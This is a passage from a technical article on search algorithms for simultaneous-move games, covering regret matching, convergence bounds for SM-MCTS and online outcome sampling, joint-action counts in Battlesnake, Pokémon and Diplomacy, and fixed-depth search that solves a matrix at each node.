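Decoupled UCT fails the test. In the biased rock-paper-scissors run where the two players' choices synchronised, each player would have done better by always playing rock, and the average regret stays at 8.3 points no matter how long the run continues.

In a two-player zero-sum matrix game, if each player's average regret is at most a small ε after many rounds, the players' average strategies must be close to equilibrium.

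1. Whatever mixture the column player has used, some row earns at least *v* against it. The row player's average payoff is within ε of the best row's, so it is at least *v* − ε.
2. The same reasoning for the column player shows that the row player's average payoff is at most *v* + ε.
3. The best row would therefore have earned at most ε more than that, or *v* + 2ε.

So even an opponent who knew the column player's average strategy could win at most 2ε more than the value of the game, and the same holds for the row player with the roles swapped. The second step works only because one player's gain is the other's loss.

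For regret matching there is also a bound on how fast regret falls. Becker and Sunberg state it for a player who learns, in every round, what each action would have earned:

$$\text{average regret after } T \text{ rounds} \;\le\; \Delta\sqrt{\frac{|A|}{T}}$$

where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. To prove it, square the positive regrets and add them up. In any round, the player's new regrets average to zero when weighted by the player's own probabilities, because the player's expected payoff is itself that weighted average. Regret matching makes the probabilities proportional to the old positive regrets, so the cross terms in the new sum of squares vanish. What remains is the squares of the new regrets, at most Δ² for each action. After *T* rounds the sum is at most $|A|\Delta^2T$, no single regret can exceed its square root, and dividing by *T* gives the bound. In the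 matching pennies run, where the players drew actual coins, the bound holds on average. After four rounds it is 0.71, and the row player's average regret was 0.25.

### From one matrix to a whole tree

A node deep in a game tree has exact payoffs only if the game ends there. Everywhere else its cells hold estimates from other nodes that are still learning. Lisý and colleagues proved in 2013 that the search converges all the same under three conditions:

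- both players use an ε-Hannan consistent rule at every node;
- the rule keeps trying every joint action, so that each gets infinitely many simulations in the long run;
- each node passes up the average of its results so far, instead of the result of the latest simulation.

For a game of at most *D* turns with payoffs between 0 and 1, they showed that the average strategies eventually form an approximate equilibrium, with probability 1. No player can then gain more than $(2D^2+\delta)\varepsilon$ by changing strategy, where δ > 0 can be as small as one likes. This holds at every position in the tree, including positions that good play would not reach.

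The proof starts at the last turn and works upwards. Nodes at the last turn are plain matrix games, so each node's average result settles within ε of its true value, and a best-responding opponent can gain at most 2ε there. One turn earlier, each cell contains an average that may be off by ε, and the selection rule adds an error of its own. The average result at this level settles within 2ε of the truth and an opponent can gain up to 4ε. At *d* turns from the end the figures are *d*ε and 2*d*ε. An opponent can exploit the strategy at every turn of the game, so the gains add up:

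$$2\varepsilon+4\varepsilon+\dots+2D\varepsilon=D(D+1)\,\varepsilon$$

A bound of $D(D+1)\varepsilon$ on each player's strategy becomes $2D(D+1)\varepsilon$ for the pair. When the 2013 proof adds up the *D* terms, it uses $2(D-1)\varepsilon$ for the gain at the root, not $2D\varepsilon$, so it gets $D^2\varepsilon$, which it doubles to $2D^2\varepsilon$. *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Kovařík and Lisý, 2017; published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2020) proves the larger bound for a slightly different algorithm, SM-MCTS-A. In the 2013 algorithm, each node averages numbers that are already averages. In SM-MCTS-A, a node still uses averages from below to update its selection rule, but computes its own average from the raw results.

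For a game of five turns, the corrected bound is 60ε, where the old one was 50ε. Both are too loose to be informative at the exploration rates that programs use. If the rule explores 10 per cent of the time, ε is about 0.1 and the bound is about 6, although payoffs run only from 0 to 1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would require an ε of 1/600, or exploring about once in 600 simulations at each node. A search that explores so rarely takes very long to detect that it has misjudged an action.

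Some of this growth with depth is real. Kovařík and Lisý construct a game for a single player who walks down a corridor. At each step the player can stop for a guaranteed reward, walk on, or take an action that gives a reward of 0. Walking to the end gives a reward of 1. Exp3 sometimes picks the zero-reward action at the last step because it explores, so its average result there is a little below 1. If the guaranteed reward one step earlier is just above that average, Exp3 learns to stop there. Exploration lowers the average at that step too, which makes an even smaller reward attractive one step before it, and so on back to the start. The player ends up with about γ*D*/3 less than it would get by walking to the end, or 0.17 less with five steps and γ = 0.1. Nobody has settled whether the worst case grows in proportion to depth, as in this corridor, or to its square, as in the theorem. Kovařík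 and Lisý suspect it grows in proportion to depth.

### A game in which raw results mislead

Most programs pass the result of the latest simulation up the tree, not an average. Kovařík and Lisý show that a Hannan consistent rule can then settle far from equilibrium. In their game, the row player chooses between stopping, for a payoff of 0, and continuing to a round of matching pennies with a value of 0.5, so the row player should always continue.

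Suppose that in matching pennies the row player repeats heads, heads, tails, tails, while the column player repeats heads, tails, tails, heads. The row player's results then alternate between 1 and 0, averaging 0.5. Each player shows each side half the time, so no fixed choice would have done better for either player and neither has any regret. Suppose also that the row player's opening choices repeat the pattern continue, stop, stop, continue.

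| Simulation | Opening choice | Next result in matching pennies | Payoff received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | continue | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | stop | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | stop | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | continue | 0 | 0 |

A node in a search tree changes only when a simulation visits it. While the row player stops in simulations 2 and 3, the matching pennies node does not change and its next result remains 0, so continuing would have given 0 both times. Continuing in all four simulations would therefore appear to have averaged 0.25. The row player also averaged 0.25, so it has no regret at the opening either. But the average strategy continues only half the time and earns 0.25, which is half the value of the game.

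Fixed patterns like these are not Hannan consistent, because an opponent who noticed them could exploit them. Kovařík and Lisý therefore have each player check at random moments that the results still fit the pattern, and switch to an ordinary low-regret rule if they do not. This makes the rules Hannan consistent, but when they play against each other they still settle on strategies that are more than 0.2 from equilibrium.

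Passing average results up the tree removes the problem. The average result of matching pennies approaches 0.5 regardless of when the visits occur, so the regret for continuing keeps growing until the row player continues almost every time.

The game proves that low regret at every node is not enough, but its selection rules are too contrived for a real program. Kovařík and Lisý therefore looked for a property that separates these rules from ordinary ones. They compare the plain average of the results from one cell with a weighted average, in which a result's weight is the number of times the opponent chose the action leading to that cell while that result was the next to be returned. In the example the weights alternate between 1 and 3, the plain average is 0.5 and the weighted average is 0.25. If the two averages always converge to each other, the search converges even without passing averages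 up the tree, but the bound on the error roughly doubles with each extra turn. For five turns it is 332ε, compared with 60ε when averages are passed up.

They could not prove that the gap between the two averages shrinks towards zero under regret matching or Exp3. It did shrink for both rules in tests on four kinds of game, with 50 runs of up to 100 million simulations each, and it shrank faster when the rules explored more. Programs that use raw results with these rules therefore have good experimental support but no proof.

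### Online outcome sampling

Counterfactual regret minimisation, a method used in poker, avoids the trap differently. In every iteration, it visits every position and runs regret matching at each decision, weighting each regret by the probability that the opponent's play leads to that decision. In the stop-or-continue game, the matching pennies node would therefore keep changing while the row player stopped, and the 0 could not persist for three turns out of four.

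Visiting every position is too slow for a search with a time limit. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games with Applications to Goofspiel* introduced a sampled version, online outcome sampling (OOS), which Bošanský and colleagues later simplified for simultaneous-move games under the name SM-OOS. SM-OOS grows a tree one node at a time, as MCTS does, and stores regrets at each node. Each simulation updates one player's regrets, alternating between the two players. The player being updated explores, while the other follows regret matching exactly.

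SM-OOS differs from ordinary regret matching in how much weight it gives each result. Suppose that after some node the exploring player's own strategy would have followed the sampled line with probability 0.5, but exploration made the program follow it with probability 0.1. SM-OOS then multiplies the result by five. If the line includes a move that the player's strategy would never make, the result gets zero weight. Exploration therefore does not distort the values that reach earlier nodes, whereas in the corridor it does.

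SM-OOS has a guarantee for a finite number of simulations. With probability at least 1 − *p*, it comes within ε of equilibrium after a number of simulations of the order of

$$\frac{|A|\,|S|^2\Delta^2}{p\,\delta^2\varepsilon^2}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of positions and δ is now the smallest probability with which the program samples any one ending of the game. That probability shrinks exponentially with depth. With three actions per player, an exploration rate of 0.6 and four turns, 1/δ can be as high as 5⁸, or about 390,000, and the formula squares it. The large multipliers also make individual results noisy. Kovařík and Lisý report that online outcome sampling converges fastest of the sampling methods in small games but often plays worse than SM-MCTS in larger ones.

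### How close the rules get in practice

Bošanský and colleagues found that regret matching and Exp3 both reached strategies with low exploitability on biased rock-paper-scissors, the game that decoupled UCT got wrong. Regret matching got there slightly faster, and less exploration gave a smaller final error.

Lisý and colleagues tested regret matching on longer games with payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 1. They varied the number of actions in two-turn games, and the number of turns in games with two actions per player. For each setting, they ran the algorithm 100 times on each of 100 random games. In every setting, exploitability fell steadily whether nodes passed up raw results or averages, but it fell slightly more slowly with averages. This difference grew with depth.

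They then searched all two-turn games with two actions per player and payoffs of 0, 0.5 or 1 for those in which regret matching was most exploitable after 1,000 simulations. They ran the two hardest games, one for each way of passing results up the tree, for a million simulations. Exploitability settled at 0.0119 in one game and 0.0367 in the other, exactly what it would be for an optimal player who moved at random 5 per cent of the time, which was the exploration rate. The search had in effect solved both games, and all the remaining error came from random moves that it had counted as part of its strategy.

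A program can remove the exploration moves from its average strategy before it plays. If it explored at rate γ, a share γ of that strategy is uniform noise, and subtracting it leaves what the selection rule itself would have played. Kovařík and Lisý prove that for a single matrix this halves the bound on exploitability, from 2γ to γ, and their experiments show a large improvement in longer games. However, the search has still learned to play against an opponent who sometimes moved at random, and exploration at later turns has still distorted the values at earlier turns.

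Kovařík and Lisý found that this remaining error grew with game depth. They ran Exp3 with an exploration rate of 0.2 on random games with three actions per player, in which each joint action adds −1, 0 or 1 to the final score. They measured the error by removing the exploratory moves and adding up the two players' exploitability. At six turns, the error settled at about 0.25 on average and always below 0.3.

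The search did much better in games that need no randomisation. It often found the exact equilibrium in a version of Oshi-Zumo with five coins per player and in a game where the player is tempted at every turn to end it too early, in some cases even with an exploration rate of 0.4. Errors in the values do less harm in such games because they matter only if they change which action looks best.

Bošanský and colleagues tested the other rules on the same five-card Goofspiel that decoupled UCT did poorly in, again for up to 500 seconds and with payoffs of −1, 0 or 1.

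| Rule | Simulations per second | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| SM-OOS | about 200,000 | fell fastest |
| Regret matching | over 260,000 | fell only slightly more slowly |
| Exp3 | 54,000 | fell slowly, eventually close to zero |
| Decoupled UCT | 190,000 | still above 0.35 at the end |

When the payoff was instead the difference in points, only SM-OOS approached zero, because exploration kept the others from doing so. Solving the same game exactly took less than a second with good pruning and about six seconds without, so there is no reason to sample in a game this small. Sampling is meant for games too large to solve, where nobody can measure how far the result is from equilibrium. In the Tron matches of the previous section, neither regret matching nor Exp3 beat the best UCB variant on the larger boards.

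### What the guarantee costs

The theorems for SM-MCTS describe its behavior in the limit and do not give the number of simulations needed. Kovařík and Lisý list a practically useful bound on convergence speed among their open problems. The bound for regret matching at a single node gives a rough estimate. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, it takes 20,000 rounds to guarantee an average regret of 0.01. With 100 actions it takes a million. Halving the regret takes four times as many rounds. In a tree, a node gets a round only when a simulation reaches it, and most simulations go elsewhere. Becker and Sunberg, whose search builds on SM-MCTS-A, speed up convergence by starting each node from regrets predicted by a neural network.

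Newer forms of regret matching are faster when the payoffs are known. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, study a version that resets negative regrets to zero and counts half of the latest round's regrets a second time when it chooses the next strategy. The players also update in turn, so one responds to the other's newest strategy. The error of the average strategies then falls as 1/*T* instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$, so ten times the accuracy takes ten times the rounds instead of a hundred. In one matrix the researchers construct, the strategies themselves converge to an equilibrium when the players take turns but stay a fixed distance away when they update together. These results assume that after each round a player learns what every action would have earned against the opponent's mixed strategy. A search that samples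 one cell per simulation does not have that information, so the faster rates apply to solving a matrix whose cells the program has already filled in.

Averaging also slows convergence. In Kovařík and Lisý's experiments, SM-MCTS-A always ended up as close to equilibrium as the version that passes up raw results, but in the worst case it needed about ten times as many simulations. This happened with Exp3 in the game that tempts players to stop early. They recommend passing up raw results in practice, although the proof that covers every Hannan consistent rule does not apply to that version.

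A fixed exploration rate leaves a permanent error, and one remedy is to explore less over time. Kovařík and Lisý prove that exploring with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ on the *t*-th visit keeps a rule fully Hannan consistent and still tries every joint action infinitely often. However, it tries some of them very rarely. A cell that neither player favours is simulated only when both explore at once, which happens with probability 1/*t*. Over a million visits to a node, this gives about 14 simulations, shared among all the cells of the matrix.

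The guarantee is also limited to two players with opposed interests. In other games, regret matching leads average play towards a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint actions from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Such a distribution may require correlated choices, which the programs in a four-snake Battlesnake game cannot arrange because each chooses its move separately.

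Regret matching also needs more memory than UCT or Exp3, which keep only a few numbers per action. It keeps an average for every joint action, because it has to look up what the other actions would have earned. Bošanský and colleagues point out that a program can store these averages in the child nodes instead of a separate table, but it still needs one for each joint action it has tried. In the 2013 version of the algorithm, a node tries every joint action once before the selection rule makes any choice. At a single node, that takes nine simulations with three actions per player and 10,000 with 100 actions per player.

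## How joint actions multiply and use up the search budget

Regret matching keeps an average for every joint action it has tried, so the cost of a search depends on how many joint actions a position has. Simultaneous choice alone does not make that number large, since matching pennies has only four. It grows because the players' options multiply. If player *i* has $m_i$ actions, a node with *n* players has

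$$J = m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_n$$

joint actions. In Battlesnake a snake can go up, down, left or right, but *Battlesnake Challenge* (2020) explains that a snake which reverses hits its own body and is out, so three useful moves remain. Two snakes have 9 joint actions, four have 81 and five have 243.

When a player commands several units, each combination of orders is a separate action, so the player's number of actions is the product of the units' option counts. In the pursuit games of *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs*, each agent moves to a neighbouring point on a map or stays put, which gives it up to five options on a square grid. With all five available to each agent, three pursuers have 125 team actions and two evaders have 25, for a total of 3,125 joint actions. A fourth pursuer would multiply that total by five.

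In Diplomacy, a power can have up to 17 units with an average of 26 valid orders each, according to *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021). One player can therefore have about 26¹⁷, or 10²⁴, possible joint actions, before counting the other players' orders. The paper also studies a version with only two of the seven powers, France and Austria, but each side still has far too many actions to list.

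An average can hide how much these counts vary within one game. *Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits for Real-Time Strategy Games* (2017) counted the possible combinations of orders in positions from a game where players build bases and command many units at once. On one map the mean was about 10¹⁷, while the median was 15,330. A few crowded positions accounted for nearly all of the mean, which excluded positions that took more than two hours to count.

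### One number per action or one per joint action

Decoupled UCT stores one average for each action of each player instead of one for each joint action, so its table grows with the sum $m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n$. For four snakes with three moves each, it stores 12 averages, while a full matrix has 81 cells. It doesn't shorten any one player's list of actions, so each Diplomacy power would still need up to 10²⁴ averages. Keeping separate averages for each unit's orders would reduce that to 17 × 26 = 442.

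The smaller table doesn't record how the players' choices interact. Suppose a program has tried all four cells of matching pennies equally often. Heads and tails both average 0.5 for the row player, as they would in a game where every cell was worth 0.5. If the column player then starts always showing heads, a program with the full matrix can read off that heads is worth 1 and tails 0. A program with only the averages has to learn this through new simulations, and the old results slow the learning. If heads had averaged 0.5 over 500 tries, its average would be only 0.75 after 500 more tries that all won.

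Keeping separate statistics for each unit also loses the interaction between a player's own orders. In Diplomacy, one unit can support another's attack. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* notes that such orders often have no visible effect except in precise combinations with others. If the partner unit picks at random among 26 orders, the supporting order helps in about one simulation in 26, so its average value is almost the same as for an order to stay put.

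Assigning credit to individual actions is similarly hard in doubles Pokémon. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a turn on which both of a player's Pokémon attack the same target. The target is immune to one attack, and the other knocks it out. A program that sees only the position before and after the turn cannot tell which attack caused the knockout, so it credits both.

The number of learning rounds does not depend on the joint count. The only action count in the regret-matching bound that Becker and Sunberg state is the player's own, so the bound is the same with one opponent or three. But each round requires the payoff of each of the player's actions against what the others chose, and those payoffs come from the cells of the matrix. The work of filling in those cells still grows with the joint count.

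### What 2,000 simulations cover

Suppose a program spreads *S* simulations evenly over all lines of play. There are $J^D$ lines of *D* turns, so the simulations reach a depth of about

$$D = \frac{\ln S}{\ln J}$$

| Joint actions per turn | Depth with 2,000 simulations | Depth with 20,000 | Lines of play over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (two snakes) | 3.5 turns | 4.5 turns | 59,049 |
| 81 (four snakes) | 1.7 turns | 2.3 turns | 3.5 billion |
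| 10,000 (100 actions each) | 0.8 turns | 1.1 turns | 10²⁰ |

The formula counts only the positions at the deepest level. If each simulation adds one node, as in SM-MCTS, 2,000 simulations with two snakes cover all 819 positions in the first three turns and about 18 per cent of those in the fourth. With four snakes, they cover the first turn and 29 per cent of the second. With 10,000 joint actions, the 2,000 simulations cover a fifth of the positions one turn away.

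Search depths in actual programs fit this arithmetic. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024) presents Albatross, a Battlesnake program that searches every line of play to a fixed depth, three turns ahead with two snakes but only one turn ahead with four. They note that search improves little on the neural network when it can evaluate only a fraction of the nodes, and that this rules out their method for games with large joint action spaces.

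The standard form of SM-MCTS, the algorithm of Lisý and colleagues, tries every joint action at a node once before it applies its selection rule. In a 100-by-100 matrix, the first 10,000 simulations therefore all stop one turn from the root. A program with a budget of 2,000 simulations leaves 8,000 cells untried and never uses its selection rule, whether that is regret matching, Exp3 or another.

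The same thing happens at every node below the root. With four snakes, the root needs 81 simulations and each of its 81 successors needs another 81, so the rule applies throughout the first two turns only after 6,642 simulations. If a program divided the rest of a 2,000-simulation budget evenly, each successor would get about 24 simulations, too few to fill its matrix.

A single visit also gives a poor estimate of a cell's value. If playouts are equally likely to end in a win or a loss, scored 1 and 0, the average of 100 playouts has a standard error of 0.05. Giving each cell 100 playouts takes 900 simulations for 9 cells and a million for 10,000. Errors in the cells also affect the strategy computed from them. If no cell is off by more than *e*, the value of the estimated matrix is within *e* of the true value, and the strategy earns within *e* of its estimated payoff, so an opponent can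 gain at most 2*e*.

Programs can avoid the template's full sweep, but each way of doing so has a drawback. Decoupled UCT can begin using its selection rule after each player has tried their own 100 actions once, which takes 100 simulations but covers only 1 per cent of the cells. The pursuit program in *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* estimates the value of every successor as soon as it expands a node, so its selection rule can work immediately, but a single simulation may require hundreds or thousands of evaluations. To keep the computation manageable, the program considers only some of the joint actions.

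Yu tested variants of PokaiTrainer, the doubles Pokémon program, in 256 games each against the unchanged version. A variant with four times the search budget won 50.8 per cent of its games, and half of its searches still went no deeper than two turns. Yu explains that each step down the tree passes through both players' choices and a chance event, so depth grows only with the logarithm of the budget. Another variant considered 24 actions per player below the root instead of 16, which raised the number of cells in each matrix from 256 to 576. The effort spent solving each matrix stayed the same, and this variant won only 42.6 per cent of its games.

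### The size of five games

A joint action includes a move from every player, so the fair comparison with chess and Go is the number of move combinations after both players have moved. The usual figures are about 35 moves per position for chess and 250 for Go, which gives about 35² combinations for chess and 250² for Go.

| Game | Options for one player | Combinations once all have moved | Chance outcomes per combination | Rounds that 2,000 simulations cover, ignoring chance |
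|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 35 | about 1,200 | none | 1.1 |
| Go | about 250 | about 62,500 | none | 0.7 |
| Battlesnake, two snakes | 3 | 9 | about 100 when one piece of food appears | 3.5 |
| Battlesnake, four snakes | 3 | 81 | about 100 when one piece of food appears | 1.7 |
| Doubles Pokémon | about 100 | about 10,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.8 |
| Diplomacy | up to 10²⁴ | 10²² at the start, 10⁴⁶ in a typical position, 10⁶⁴ at most | none | below 0.15 |

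The Pokémon row uses Yu's estimates, and a count from the rules gives a somewhat larger figure. Angliss and colleagues count four moves with up to three targets each, plus two switches, for 14 options per Pokémon. A Pokémon that can also use a once-per-battle transformation as it moves has 26. A player with one Pokémon of each kind has 26 × 14 = 364 combinations, and two such players have about 132,000 joint actions. Angliss and colleagues' software has 107 action codes for each Pokémon, but few of them are legal on any one turn.

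*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* measured the number of legal joint actions across all seven powers in Diplomacy. It found 10^22.3 on the first turn, a median of 10^45.8 and a maximum of 10^64.3. The first-turn number is consistent with 22 starting units that have about ten orders each. The figure of 26 orders per unit roughly agrees with the median, since the board's 34 supply centres can each maintain one unit and 26³⁴ is about 10⁴⁸. It understates the maximum, which would require about 78 orders for each of 34 units.

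Random events multiply the number of positions further, as when food appears on random squares in Battlesnake. If one piece can land on any of about 100 free squares, a two-snake game has about 900 possible next positions instead of 9. With 2,000 simulations, a search that gives each position its own node gets 1.1 turns deep instead of 3.5.

In Pokémon, a damaging move has 16 possible damage rolls and, by Angliss and colleagues' loose count, five ways to land or fail, which makes 80 outcomes. When four Pokémon use such moves in the same turn, there are 80⁴, or about 41 million, combined outcomes. Including the players' choices, their worst case is about 3.4 × 10¹² outcomes per turn.

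Most of those outcomes differ only by a few points of damage. Yu's game engine keeps them together in one position and splits the position only when the difference matters, for example when some damage rolls would knock out the target and others would not. Over 500 random opening turns, this left a median of 9 outcomes per joint action and a maximum of 18,176. In training, PokaiTrainer kept at most eight outcomes, which covered about 97 per cent of the probability. Sampling does worse on the most varied turns. On one turn with 960 distinct outcomes, 256 samples missed outcomes with a combined probability of 17 per cent.

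In one respect, chance uses up less of the search budget than the players' choices do. A cell's value is an average over its chance outcomes, and the precision of a sampled average depends on the number of samples and the spread of the results, not on how many outcomes are possible. Chance mainly makes the search shallower, because simulations that choose the same joint action end up in different positions.

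### Why selective search saves less

If MCTS spread its simulations evenly across actions, Go would be harder to search than four-player Battlesnake and about as hard as doubles Pokémon. MCTS works in Go because it does not spread them evenly, so the number of joint actions cannot fully explain why it struggles in simultaneous-move games.

Suppose a player in a turn-based game has 100 moves and the opponent has 100 replies to each, which makes 10,000 outcomes. To confirm that one move is best, the program has to check all 100 replies to it. For each of the other 99 moves, it needs only one reply that makes the result no better than the best move's worst outcome, because the opponent will see the move and can choose that reply. This takes 199 of the 10,000 outcomes. *ε-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) argues that sampling methods that ignore this are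 wasteful, because many comparisons among the replies to one move have no bearing on which move is best.

When moves are simultaneous, a single bad reply does not rule out a move. In matching pennies, heads gets 0 against tails, but the row player still needs to play heads half the time, since the opponent has to choose without seeing the move. To reject a row, a program must show that the row's expected payoff against the opponent's equilibrium mixture is below the value of the game, so it needs the row's payoff in every column that mixture uses.

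A mixed equilibrium also spreads the simulations across several joint actions at each level. Suppose a turn-based search gives 90 per cent of its visits to the best move at every node. Out of 2,000 simulations, about 700 follow the main line for ten moves. If both players in a simultaneous game mix evenly between two actions, each pair of choices gets a quarter of the visits. After five turns, or ten individual moves, about two simulations are left on any one line.

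Decoupled UCT's results also go out of date more quickly than estimates for individual cells, which stay useful throughout the search because a position's value does not depend on how often the players reach it. Decoupled UCT relies on an average for each single action, and that average depends on what the opponent was playing at the time. As the opponent's mixture shifts, the algorithm has to spend simulations on actions it has already tried many times.

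### How many cells an equilibrium depends on

The cost of confirming an equilibrium depends on how many actions it uses. Take a matrix with *n* actions per player and an equilibrium in which each player mixes *k* of them. To check it, a program needs the payoffs of the *k* rows against every column, which shows that the column player cannot do better, and the payoffs of every row against the *k* columns, which shows the same for the row player. The two sets share $k^2$ cells, so the total is $2nk - k^2$. For *n* = 100:

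| Actions each player mixes | Cells that matter | Share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 2% |
| 2 | 396 | 4% |
| 5 | 975 | 10% |
| 10 | 1,900 | 19% |
| 50 | 7,500 | 75% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100% |

If each player has a single best action, the number is 199, the same as in the turn-based example. Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Query-Efficient Algorithm to Find all Nash Equilibria* that cells in neither a chosen row nor a chosen column can change without affecting the equilibria. The saving disappears only when the players mix over most of their actions.

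A search does not know in advance which actions those are, and finding them takes more work than checking them. Maiti and colleagues describe two known extremes. If the matrix has a strict equilibrium in single actions, an algorithm can find it by looking at a number of cells proportional to *n*. If the equilibrium mixes every row and column, any algorithm needs a number proportional to *n*² on some matrices. Their own algorithm covers the cases in between and looks at about $nk^5$ cells, times logarithmic factors, which is a large saving for huge matrices with small mixtures. For *n* = 100 and *k* = 2, however, $nk^5$ is 3,200 and the logarithms push the bound past 10,000, the number of cells in the whole matrix, so the bound guarantees no saving.

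Finding an approximate equilibrium can take fewer queries than finding an exact one. In *Towards Characterizing the First-order Query Complexity of Learning (Approximate) Nash Equilibria*, Hadiji, Sachs and van Erven (2023) study queries that reveal the expected payoffs of all of a player's actions against the opponent's current mixture. In a matrix with *K* actions per player, finding an exact equilibrium takes a number of queries proportional to *K*, and *K* queries are enough to read the whole matrix. Getting within ε of equilibrium takes at most about $\ln(K)/\varepsilon$ queries. Ignoring constant factors, for 100 actions that is roughly 46 queries at ε = 0.1 and 460 at ε = 0.01, compared with 100 to read the whole matrix.

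In a tree search, evaluating 100 actions against an opponent who randomizes among ten takes far more computation than one simulation, because each of the 1,000 joint actions leads to a position that needs its own estimate.

### Does simultaneous choice cancel the advantage?

Mahlau and colleagues argue that MCTS suits turn-based games because it searches deeply in promising regions. In simultaneous games, they write, the best action's strong dependence on the other players' actions "nullifies this advantage". The cell counts suggest a weaker conclusion, that this dependence removes most of the advantage only when an equilibrium mixes many actions.

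Their tests had mixed results. They adapted AlphaZero to simultaneous games with several kinds of search, trained five networks for each kind, and played them against a decoupled UCT program with a handwritten evaluation, at 2,000 search iterations.

- In Tron, MCTS with regret matching and SM-OOS did best. Both sample selectively.
- In two-player Battlesnake, fixed-depth search won by a large margin when it solved each matrix for a logit equilibrium, in which players favour better actions smoothly.
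- In four-player Battlesnake, the same fixed-depth search came first again, but decoupled UCT was close behind.

The Tron result fits the cell counts, since Tron rarely requires a mixed strategy. Two-player Battlesnake is a poor test of selectivity because three full turns contain only 729 lines of play, so searching selectively saves little.

The comparison also changes both the search method and the way the program solves each matrix. Fixed-depth search with a Nash equilibrium at each node was one of the two weakest methods in Tron, so Mahlau and colleagues left it out of the later tests. That method also searched every line evenly, so the way the program solved each matrix must account for part of the good results. A year later, Becker and Sunberg instead built their program on regret-matching tree search.

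Pokémon programs provide evidence that selective deepening can still help where players often have to guess. Foul Play searched about twice as deep after it switched to MCTS, although its treatment of simultaneous moves changed at the same time. In PokaiTrainer, Yu combined a larger budget with a longer list of the program's own candidate actions below the root. The share of searches that reached at least three turns rose from 18 to 56 per cent, and these versions won between 52 and 59 per cent of their games against the original. One of them won 63.7 per cent when it used twice as many iterations to solve each matrix. The best versions took four to six times as long per move.

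Even when each player uses only one action in an equilibrium, confirming it requires checking every alternative action at least once. With two players and 100 actions each, that means checking 199 cells of the payoff matrix. A Diplomacy power with 17 units has about 10²⁴ actions, which is too many to check, and the programs that search in Diplomacy examine only a few dozen per power.

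## Searching to a fixed depth and solving a matrix at every node

When a game's matrices are small, fixed-depth search can fill in every cell instead of sampling joint actions. It builds every line of play to a set depth, estimates the value of each position at the bottom, and computes an equilibrium of every matrix on the way back to the root. It has no selection rule, so it avoids the error that exploration leaves in SM-MCTS. But it has to work through every joint action at every node, unless it can prove that some of them do not matter.

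### The procedure

A search to depth *d* has five steps.

1. Starting from the current position, generate the position that follows each joint action, and continue until every line is *d* turns long or the game has ended.
2. Give each finished game its actual result, and estimate the other positions at the bottom with an evaluation function.
3. At each position one turn higher, write these values into a matrix and solve it, which means finding its value and an equilibrium strategy for each player. If chance can lead from one joint action to several positions, the cell holds the average of their values, weighted by probability.
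4. Pass the value of the matrix up to the cell that leads to it, and repeat until the root.
5. At the root, draw a move at random from the equilibrium strategy.

Step 4 is an equilibrium backup. Minimax search in chess is the special case in which only one player has a choice at each position, so the matrix has a single row or column and its value is the largest or smallest entry.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the program can solve each matrix by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explains the idea by starting from a target. Suppose the row player would be satisfied with an expected payoff of *v*, whatever the opponent does. Each column then sets one condition on the row player's probabilities, and the best strategy is the one that meets all the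 conditions for the largest possible *v*:

$$\max_{v,\,\sigma}\; v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a \sigma(a)\,A_{ab} \ge v \;\text{ for every column } b,\qquad \sum_a \sigma(a) = 1,\qquad \sigma(a)\ge 0$$

Here $A_{ab}$ is the payoff in row *a* and column *b*, and σ(*a*) is the probability of playing row *a*. The program has one unknown for each row, plus *v*. Its solution gives the value to pass up the tree and the row player's strategy. A mirror-image program gives the column player's strategy.

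### From Shapley to minimax-Q

The recursion is older than computer game-playing. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for what he called stochastic games, in which two players choose at the same time and their choices determine both a payoff and the probabilities of the next position. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in its entry *Stochastic game*, credits Shapley with the first definition of such games. Write val[*A*] for the value of a matrix *A*. The value of position *s* with *k* turns to go is then

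$$V_k(s)=\mathrm{val}\big[A_k(s)\big],\qquad A_k(s)_{ab}=r(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{k-1}(s')$$

where *r* is the immediate payoff and *P* the probability of moving to position *s′*. A fixed-depth search applies this formula *d* times, starting from the evaluation function as $V_0$, but only to positions that the players can reach from the current one.

Shapley assumed that the game has some chance of ending at every turn. The values then converge to the same answer as *k* grows, whatever the starting estimates, and each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current position. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) gives the proof, which uses the result from the previous section that errors of at most *e* in a matrix's entries shift its value by at most *e*. Because the game continues with a probability below 1, each application of the formula shrinks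 any error in the starting estimates.

Littman turned the recursion into a learning rule, minimax-Q, for a learner that does not know the rules in advance. The learner keeps a value estimate for every combination of position, own action and opponent's action. After each move it adjusts the estimate for what just happened, solves the linear program for that position, and stores the position's new value. Ordinary Q-learning ignores the opponent's action and takes the maximum over the learner's own actions.

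Littman compared the two rules in a two-player soccer game on a 4 by 5 grid, training each program against a copy of itself for a million steps. The Q-learning program won 76 per cent of its games against a hand-written opponent, and minimax-Q won 54 per cent. He then froze each program and trained a challenger to beat it. The Q-learning program won no games against its challenger, because every fixed way of attacking has a perfect defence. Minimax-Q won 37.5 per cent, short of the 50 per cent that an exact equilibrium would guarantee, so it had not fully converged. Littman also warned that solving a linear program at every learning step takes a lot of computation, and a tree search would have to do this at every node.

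### A two-turn example

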